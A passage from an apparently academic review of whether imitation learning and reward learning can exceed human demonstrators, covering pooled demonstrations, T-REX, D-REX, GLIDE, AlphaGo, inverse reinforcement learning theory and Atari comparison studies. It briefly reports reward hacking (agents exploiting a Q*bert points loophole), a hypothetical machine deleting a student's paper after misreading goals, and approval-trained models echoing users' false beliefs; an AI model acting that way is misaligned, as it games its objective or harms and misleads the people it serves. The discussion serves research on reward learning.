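Averaging several attempts can also cancel mistakes. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) used this idea to teach a helicopter aerobatics. An expert pilot flew each manoeuvre a few times, never perfectly. The algorithm treated the flights as attempts at the same path, estimated the path the pilot intended, and learned how the helicopter behaves close to it. The helicopter then tried to follow the estimated path.

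Coates and colleagues report that the autonomous helicopter flew better in every case than the pilot had in the demonstrations. It performed the first autonomous loops, tic-tocs and hurricanes, did flips and rolls far better than earlier autonomous helicopters, and flew a complete airshow. This is one of the clearest cases of a copy outperforming a skilled person, and it came a decade before Leike and colleagues' paper.

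Averaging helps here because the pilot's errors differ from one flight to the next. If four flights are each a metre off the intended path at a given point, in unrelated directions, their average is typically half a metre off. Averaging does not remove an error the pilot makes on every flight, such as always drifting a metre to the left.

The same condition applies to a group of people. A perfect copy of a group behaves like a randomly chosen member at each decision. If the quality of each decision can be scored separately, its expected reward is the group's average, which can't exceed that of the best member:

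$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is the behaviour of person $i$ and $\bar f$ is the mixture of all $k$ of them. Lowering the temperature makes the copy choose the most common action more often, as in a vote. Suppose three drivers each know a different third of a track perfectly and choose at random among three actions elsewhere. Each driver is right on 56% of decisions overall. At any bend, one driver always takes the right action and the other two each take it a third of the time, so its probability in the mixture is also 56%. The two wrong actions get 22% each. A copy that always takes the most common action drives the whole track perfectly, which none of the drivers could do.

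Suppose instead that drivers outside their own third all have the same bad habit rather than choosing at random. The wrong action then gets two votes out of three at every bend, so pooling the drivers produces a copy that is always wrong and does worse than any one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three networks to continue the written record of a game, using games played on the website Lichess over ten months of 2023. The first network's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, the second's from players up to 1300, and the third's from players up to 1500. The networks never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. A network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. To estimate the networks' ratings, each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

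At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of roughly 1500. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player should score more than 90% against someone rated 450 points lower, so the gain for the network limited to 1000 was large. At a temperature of 1, neither network outperformed the best players in its data.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the first network's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonable moves until they blunder. Because different players blunder in different ways, the network's most likely move avoids many of those blunders.

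The network limited to 1500 didn't outperform the best players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In positions that came up often, stronger players also chose a narrower range of moves, which left less disagreement for a vote to resolve. Three datasets aren't much evidence for this explanation. It is also possible that a network of this size that isn't shown the board can't get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from.

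Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Their theory also assumes that the copy faces the same kinds of situation as the demonstrators. A copy might do something new by recombining skills. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) propose measuring imitators by this ability instead of by how well they replay demonstrations, but they report no experiments. The helicopter project had already produced an example. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) extended their method so that the helicopter could fly a "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the expert had demonstrated only flips on the spot. The flips alone can't have specified the new manoeuvre, so the engineers must have supplied some of the description.

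### Extrapolating from a ranking

If the demonstrations vary in quality and someone ranks them, a learner can identify what the better ones have in common and do more of it. Suppose three attempts at a lap of the toy track end in crashes at sections two, five and eight, and a person ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward for each completed section explains the ranking, and it scores a full lap higher than any of the demonstrations.

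T-REX, the method that Brown and colleagues compared with the best demonstration, trains a network $\hat r$ to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. It uses the same preference formula as Christiano and colleagues' reward model. A few demonstrations provide many training examples, because T-REX compares short sections of them. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations and 6,000 pairs of sections, and hid the on-screen score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained an agent to maximise $\hat r$. Unlike Christiano and colleagues' method, T-REX needs no human judgements while the agent trains.

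The software picked a section from each demonstration, and the section from the better one never started earlier in the game than the section from the worse one. This encouraged the network to reward progress through the game. Assuming that progress is good is sensible for most Atari games, but it adds information that wasn't in the ranking.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for a person to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

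1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise, replacing between 2% and 100% of its actions with random ones in the Atari experiments.
3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX and maximise it.

Features that become rarer as the noise increases are probably things the demonstrator wanted, and those that become more common are probably things they avoided. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, the reward doesn't need to include it.

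Brown and colleagues also worked out when a learned reward is accurate enough to guarantee an improvement. If it is wrong by at most $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ in any state, it is enough that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible policy, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's feature totals are from that policy's. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2, when earning one point at every step is worth 100. A bad demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, and the guarantee does not cover a demonstrator who is already within two points of the best policy.

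The table compares each method with the best of its own demonstrations, which came from partly trained agents. The D-REX figures are for the best of three training runs. The last column gives the best score of the person in Hester and colleagues' experiment, who didn't play Space Invaders.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Hester's player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
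| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 19,844 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 79 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 803 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested | 99,320 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 101,120 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | no data |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven, and on both of its simulated robots. But Breakout was the only game in which either method beat the human player.

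Some of the gains are also suspicious. In Q*bert, the T-REX agent learned to score repeatedly by making an enemy jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly in that game, so the agent's success may have been luck. D-REX used a known loophole in Q*bert that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, the T-REX reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Among very weak players, the better ones keep the ball in play longer, but doing so isn't enough to win.

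Most of the T-REX rankings came from the games' true scores. When Brown and colleagues instead paid people online to compare the demonstrations, the people's answers agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. With demonstrations from human novices, ranked by true score, it beat the best demonstration in three of five games. In the simulated walking tasks, even ranking a learning agent's attempts by the order it produced them was good enough on most tests.

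The D-REX experiments also tested ordinary imitation. Behavioural cloning did slightly better than the demonstrator's average on three of nine tasks. Brown and colleagues expect a clone to do only slightly better at best, and only if the demonstrator's mistakes are close to random. But on the one-legged hopper, GAIL averaged 2,700, more than twice the best demonstration's 1,168. GAIL's reward is never negative, so an agent that stays upright longer can collect more of it, which may have raised its score by accident. Such an accident doesn't contradict the ceiling argument, which is about exact copies, but it means a score above the demonstrator's doesn't prove that a method learned the goal of the task.

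### Giving the demonstrator help

An imitator may also outperform the person under Christiano's proposal in the Arbital essay, which is to imitate a person and an AI helper together. It could do so without outperforming the pair it copies.

For some of their Counter-Strike recordings, Pearce and Zhu helped their expert play better simply by slowing the game to half speed. The agent learned from the improved play and used it at normal speed.

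Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, applied the idea to three robot tasks: moving a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any, passing a marker from one robot hand to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. People operating the robot by remote control succeeded in at most one of ten attempts at each task.

In GLIDE, a coding agent writes a program that sits between the operator and the robot. The program changes any movement the operator proposes that is likely to cause a failure, for example by limiting the tilt of a plate. After each round of attempts, the coding agent examines the videos and revises the program. In nine of ten attempts in one round of the marker task, the robot stood the marker upright and then knocked it over while letting go. The next version of the program held the hand still while the fingers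 opened and then allowed only a slow vertical retreat.

With the final programs, operators succeeded on 70% to 90% of attempts. Song and colleagues then trained policies by imitation, using the corrected command as the label, so the policies copied the combined output of operator and program. The policies succeeded on 70% of attempts with the tomatoes and 60% with the marker and the wine, with the same programs still correcting their movements. The robots did far better than an unaided operator, but there is no sign that they beat the operator and program working together.

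A person could repeat the process by using each new copy as a helper for the next set of recordings. Whether this keeps working depends on how much skill is lost in each round of copying. Suppose a person with a helper fails half as often as the helper alone, and copying adds five percentage points to the failure rate. Starting from a helper that fails 40% of the time, the next copies fail 25%, 17.5% and 13.75% of the time. The rate never drops below 10%, because at 10% the help removes five percentage points and copying adds them back.

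### Starting with imitation and continuing with a reward

The most successful way to outperform the demonstrator has been to stop imitating. Hester and colleagues recount that the Go program AlphaGo began with a network trained on 30 million expert moves. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) classes this stage as learning from demonstration. AlphaGo's developers at DeepMind then used this network as the starting point for a second one, which improved by playing against itself with winning as the reward. The second network won more than 80% of its games against the purely imitative one. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

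The human games still had some use after AlphaGo had trained by playing against itself. When AlphaGo looked ahead during a match, it took its candidate moves from the network trained to imitate human players. That network worked better in this role than the one trained by self-play, probably because human players consider a wider variety of promising moves.

A year later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to learn, which illustrates the ceiling argument. However, Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, and few other tasks have all of these.

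In mathematics and programming, a program can check a final answer or run a test. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that had first learned to predict text, which is imitation on a huge scale. The developers then rewarded it mainly for correct answers, with no worked solutions to copy. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Newer models score far higher, but R1-Zero shows the effect of the reward more clearly because its developers skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions between the two stages. The gain came from the reward, although a model that hadn't first learned from human text would hardly ever have produced a correct answer to reward.

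Robots have followed the same path more slowly, because someone has to judge their attempts and reset the scene. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described robots that first learned from demonstrations and then practised tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. People marked attempts as successes or failures and sometimes took over to correct the robot. The software used these judgements to estimate which actions had brought the robot closer to success, and trained the policy to favour them. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work per hour as versions that hadn't practised this way, and failed about half as often. These figures don't establish that the robots outperformed the people who had operated them.

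### Which of these are still imitation

A method is still imitation if the learner finds out which behaviour is better only from what the demonstrators did. By this standard, some methods are closer to imitation than others.

| Method | Where the judgement of what is better comes from |
|---|---|
| Taking the usual action | How often the demonstrator chose it |
| Pooling flights or chess players | What the attempts have in common |
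| Imitating a person with AI help | The helper, before or during recording |
| D-REX | The assumption that random actions make things worse |
| T-REX | A game's score or human judges |
| DQfD, AlphaGo and R1-Zero | A game's score, a win or a correct answer |

Copying a demonstrator's usual action and pooling several demonstrators' actions are both forms of imitation. They can beat a demonstrator's average performance, or even the best member of a group, by removing mistakes that the demonstrators didn't make consistently. Syed and Schapire's apprentice belongs in the same category as T-REX because its designer specified which features were good. The Atari agents belong there too because they learned from human comparisons.

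Imitating a person with AI help is harder to classify. GLIDE's policies learn by ordinary imitation, but the coding agent had already judged which movements led to failure, and its program kept correcting the robot afterwards. The outside information is in the recordings and the program rather than the training objective.

D-REX uses no scores or human judgements, and its assumption that more random actions make performance worse is true of almost any competent demonstrator. But beating the demonstrator requires a further assumption, that the agent should go further than the demonstrator did in whatever ways the demonstrator differs from a random policy. This is a guess about what the demonstrator wanted, and in Pong it made the agent worse.

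## Whether behaviour reveals goals well enough to improve on it

Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle outperform a demonstrator by inferring the person's goal and then pursuing it better. But a recording of a driver's detour looks the same whether the driver made a mistake or was avoiding a school crossing.

### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015, Christiano posed a version of this problem without the practical difficulties. The machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was wide open.

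A table of what a person would do in every situation predicts that person perfectly, but acting on it leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better, the machine has to decide which entries in the table are mistakes. Choosing the model that predicts best, as programmers normally do, doesn't help, because many different accounts of the person's mistakes predict the same table. Any improvement on the person has to come from the machine's model of human error, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

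For example, suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time. Under the preference formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons, with a factor $\beta$ for how reliably the person picks the better option, the difference in reward is

$$r_A-r_B=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\frac{1.39}{\beta}.$$

| Assumption about the person | $\beta$ | Reward of A minus reward of B | Best choice |
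|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better option | 1 | 1.39 | A |
| Is twice as consistent | 2 | 0.69 | A |
| Usually picks the worse option | −1 | −1.39 | B |

All three assumptions fit the choices exactly, and recording more choices between A and B wouldn't separate them. The difference between 1.39 and 0.69 is often harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best option unchanged. The sign matters much more, because it determines whether a machine that tries to improve on the person always picks A or always picks B. People do choose what they like least in some situations, though hardly anyone thinks they generally do. For example, someone who spends 80% of their breaks on their phone may wish they had gone for a walk.

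Most error models in inverse reinforcement learning treat people as rational agents with random noise. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a messy collection of processes shaped by evolution. He suspects that any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what a helpful machine should pursue.

### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

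In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The machine is given the person's policy $\pi$ and has to find a planner and reward for which $p(R)=\pi$.

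Some absurd pairs pass this test:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the person's policy | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Copy the person |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Anything the person wouldn't do |
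| The person's real planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The person's real reward with its sign reversed | What the person wants least |

A planner that ignores the reward it is given is compatible with any reward, so behaviour alone can't rule any out. Ng and Russell could exclude the zero reward by requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one, but this doesn't work if the person may be irrational.

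When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the first three rows of the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the real one.

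The proof assumes the machine knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, so collecting more data wouldn't help. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which finding a maximum or reversing a sign takes little code. A language could make the real pair the shortest program, but its designer would already have to know that pair. Most importantly, the proof allows the planner to be any function.

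Mindermann and Armstrong also think the real pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, but this part is a conjecture. They argue that a full description of someone's biases contains a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. If the conjecture is wrong, preferring simplicity still leaves the real pair roughly tied with the absurd ones.

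Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the best policy under some reward earns 10 and the worst earns −10. If the reward's sign is reversed, a machine whose policy earned $x$ now earns $-x$, while the best policy still earns 10. The machine's shortfall is $10-x$ under the original reward and $10+x$ under the reversed one, so at least one is 10 or more, which is half the worst possible shortfall. An earlier version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), proves this in general. It compares the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

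The theorem doesn't show that suitable assumptions are hard to find. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share beliefs, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that don't come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

### Starting with a short list of errors

Christiano accepts that inverse reinforcement learning works in narrow tasks, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly accurate. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

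Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's restaurant preferences by considering six possible planners, which differed in whether they gave in to temptation, whether they foresaw it, and whether they knew which restaurants were open. Armstrong and Mindermann say this success is unsurprising because none of the six pursued the opposite of its goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models' choices. It estimates their preferences together with limited planning, a habit of repeating earlier actions, and occasional random lapses, which might otherwise be mistaken for preferences.

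A machine may misread a person's goals if the error the person made is not on its list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work. A machine that allows only for a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

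### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list by training a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and each of their two versions added a further assumption. In the first, the machine is given the person's rewards for some tasks, learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer rewards in the others. The second assumes the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and further training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

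The researchers tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators, six of which acted with random noise, in small grid worlds. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner earned by pursuing the inferred reward. The last column shows the results when the network is replaced with an exact planning calculation that treats the demonstrator as nearly optimal.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisy | Learned from known rewards | Learned from near-optimal start | Exact calculation |
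|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was an imperfect planner, and when the demonstrator was optimal, it did about ten percentage points worse than the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended an approach between the two.

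The exact calculation averaged 96% across the six demonstrators without noise, five of whom were biased, and 48% across the six with noise. Ignoring the biases therefore did little damage in these worlds. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square and stays there reveals which square is best, even if the route was strange. Biases that lead people to the wrong place would do more damage.

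When the researchers trained the planner and rewards together without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards yielded only 3%, about what a random reward would yield. As the theorem predicted, the network could fit the behaviour with almost any reward. These experiments used no human data, and someone would still have to find tasks in which a person's reward is known. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the paper, mentioned that some economists pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one.

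Shah told Filan that he had become more sympathetic to the simple noisy model. It gives every action some probability and gives better actions a higher probability, which covers most of what an error model needs to do. But if someone makes the same mistake every time, the model is likely to infer that they wanted the result.

### Choosing what the person faces

A machine can't determine a person's reward by watching them do a single task, but it could learn more by setting the tasks itself. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the machine add a known bonus to the person's unknown reward. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If they stay, their own reward for that state plus the bonus must be at least 0.

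Suppose the reward for a state is −0.3, and the machine starts with a range of −1 to 1. With no bonus for staying, the person leaves, so the reward is at most 0. They stay for a bonus of 0.5, so it is at least −0.5, and leave when the bonus is 0.25, so it is at most −0.25. Each task halves the range, and after seven tasks the machine can estimate the reward to within 0.01. It can do this for every state at once.

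This solves the problem only if the person behaves optimally. Someone who treats every bonus as worth half its real value would start staying at a bonus of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The machine would then infer a reward of −0.6, just as precisely.

The machine can't usually choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues also studied a version in which tasks arrive in any order and the person demonstrates only when the machine's plan falls short by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The number of such failures is at most proportional to $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of features in the reward. The machine may never learn the exact reward, but if the same task keeps coming up, it can repeat the demonstration. Besides giving demonstrations, the person has to recognise when a plan isn't good enough.

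### Identification results from 2026

Economists have studied the same problem for decades, using records such as when a bus company replaced its engines. Kang shows that their model of choice is mathematically equivalent to noisy-rational inverse reinforcement learning. In both, even perfect data cannot show whether a state is attractive in itself or because of where it leads, which is the ambiguity that Fu and colleagues faced. Economists resolve it by fixing the reward of one action in every state, such as the known cost of a new engine. They can then work out the rewards of all other actions from how often people choose them, provided the noise has the assumed form and they know how much people discount the future.

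A machine may not need to resolve the ambiguity completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if someone acts in environments that differ enough from one another, the reward inferred from their behaviour can transfer to a new environment even when it isn't fully determined.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dropped the assumption of a particular kind of noise. Instead, a person states how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible return, and the machine keeps every reward consistent with those limits. Suppose three routes have rewards that add up to 1. One driver alternates between routes A and B, another alternates between A and C, and the stated limit for each is 0.5. The machine can rule out a reward of 1 for B, because the second driver would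 then fall 1 short, and a reward of 1 for C, because the first driver would. A reward of 1 for A fits both drivers, so the machine has some evidence for A even though neither driver always takes it.

A reward of 0.5 each for B and C also fits these two drivers, so their behaviour doesn't identify the true reward. Kim and colleagues proved that with suitable variety among the demonstrators, the best policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also constructed cases where maximum-entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount. However, the limits must be right. If someone says the drivers are within 0.3 of the best, the machine will rule out a reward of 1 for A, even if that is the true reward. The limits are a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, and whoever sets them has to know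 enough about good driving.

### A person who teaches

The methods described so far treat the person as someone to observe. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Someone making coffee quickly won't show a robot where the spare beans are. The paper also points out that a robot shouldn't adopt the person's reward as its own, because a person wanting coffee doesn't mean the robot should want coffee for itself.

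"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models learning from a human as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither has to be added as a separate goal.

In one example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. They can make two items, after which the robot will make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An efficient person makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects efficient behaviour concludes that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

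Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid with 500 random reward functions. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that chose its route to be informative also visited other good areas, and the robot did better on every measure. The robot benefited even though it used ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching.

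The human in these simulations was a program designed with knowledge of how the robot would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming both players to follow an agreed strategy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though the results might help in training human teachers. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculations much faster and relaxed the requirement that the human be rational. The robot still needs some assumption about how the person's actions relate to their wishes, so the theorem still applies, but cooperation lets the person deliberately make those wishes easier to infer.

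### Whether comparisons escape the problem

Choosing the better of two clips is behaviour too. A judge who always picks the clip they think is worse gives the same answers as a good judge with the opposite taste, so reward modelling also needs a model of human error. But assuming that people usually pick the clip they think is better is more modest than assuming that they usually act in the best way.

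A person learning to stack blocks might have their tower fall in 60% of attempts. A machine that treats the outcomes as noisy choices will infer that a collapse is worth 0.41 more than a tower. But if the same person were shown videos of both, they would almost always pick the tower. The machine can learn from this comparison that the collapse was a mistake, which Christiano's table doesn't show, and it doesn't need to know why the tower fell.

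Judges make systematic errors as well. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are almost equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is easy to miss. Both can produce answers close to 50–50, and an ordinary reward model treats both as small differences in quality. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

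$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the judge pays to it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for longer answers. In the 80% example, a default of 1.39 would explain the choices even if A and B were equally good. Xing proved that comparisons alone can't generally separate these three quantities.

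Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most judges are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The standard model gives B the highest score because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The example is contrived, since judges would have to notice C's faults easily beside B and hardly at all beside A. But Xing also found inconsistent patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. The patterns were too large to be sampling noise, and no single score per answer could explain them. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but voters with different tastes might too.

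Judges can also be wrong about the facts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that standard training treats users as knowing the truth, when they may hold false beliefs and favour evidence that supports those beliefs. A language model trained for approval can then learn to repeat the user's assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that comparisons can produce useful policies but only partly determine the underlying reward.

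Collecting more comparisons is an inefficient way to make up for inattention. In Xing's model, halving the judge's attention quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better, and if the judge ignores the relevant difference entirely, no number of answers is enough. Giving the judge more time, or a tool that reveals the difference, can help even then.

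## What demonstrations and comparisons cost and achieved in direct tests

Supporters of comparisons argued in 2017 and 2018 that ordinary people could supply them cheaply. Whether comparisons are cheaper than demonstrations depends on how many hours each takes, how skilled the people have to be, and how much a machine can learn from an hour of their work.

### Hours, skill and information

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of their Atari experiments in a footnote. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The agent trained for about a day on a rented machine that cost about $700 a month, so computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labour.

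The minimum wage is a reasonable price for comparisons because the contractors needed only a short description of the task. The price of a demonstration depends on the skill it requires. A good Atari player might not charge much more than the minimum wage, but a pilot who can fly helicopter aerobatics would, and hardly anyone could demonstrate the simulated robot's backflip, however much they were paid.

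The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one *bit* of information, and less if the person makes mistakes. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person gives the wrong one with probability $p$, a comparison carries

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.53 for one who is wrong 10% of the time. At 1,000 comparisons an hour, the second judge supplies about 530 bits an hour.

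An Atari player chooses among 18 actions, and a recording at 15 actions a second contains 54,000 choices an hour. Each choice carries at most 4.2 bits, for a total of about 225,000 bits an hour. The true figure is much lower, since a player who is moving left usually keeps moving left. But even if 99% of the recording were predictable, the rest would still contain about four times as many bits as the comparisons supply. More bits don't necessarily make for better teaching, because much of a recording reflects the player's habits and mistakes, whereas every comparison is about which of two outcomes is better.

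### Nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested demonstrations and comparisons, separately and together, on agents that never saw the score. For the demonstrations, they reused Hester and colleagues' recordings of an expert game tester. Six of their nine games came from the 2017 work on comparisons. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring at random hardly ever finds points in them.

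Training combined the two kinds of teaching:

1. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its games. Each clip lasts 25 actions, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. A reward model learns from these comparisons, using the same preference formula as in 2017.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with the reward model's scores attached.
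5. The policy plays another 100,000 steps for the predicted reward, the annotator compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times.

Imitation comes first because clips of random play would give the annotator little to compare. The second round of imitation is necessary because the learning algorithm, DQfD, also uses the rewards along a demonstration, which are not available until there is a reward model to supply them.

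A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play. The compared clips covered at most 340,000 of those steps, less than 1%. Ibarz and colleagues also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. In some runs, the software automatically added comparisons by pairing each early clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as better.

In most runs, the annotator was a program that chose whichever clip earned more points. The table shows average scores from runs with this program and the full 6,800 comparisons. Scores in the third column come from runs that also used the free comparisons, and the last column gives the length of the demonstrations.

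| Game | Demonstrator | Demonstrations and comparisons | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and game score | Minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 3,000 | 5,170 | 43 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 100 | 310 | 12 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,930 | 47 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | no figure | 106,000 | 37 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | no progress | 4,640 | 20 |
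| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 | 20 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | no progress | 42,500 | 12 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 5,800 | 21,800 | 84 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 1,000 | 12,400 | 64 |

The combined method beat pure imitation in most games. Ibarz and colleagues report seven games in one place and every game but Private Eye in another. Pure imitation was easy to beat, because Hester and colleagues' clones had usually scored below the player's worst game. The combined method beat the demonstrator's average in three games and fell below it in six.

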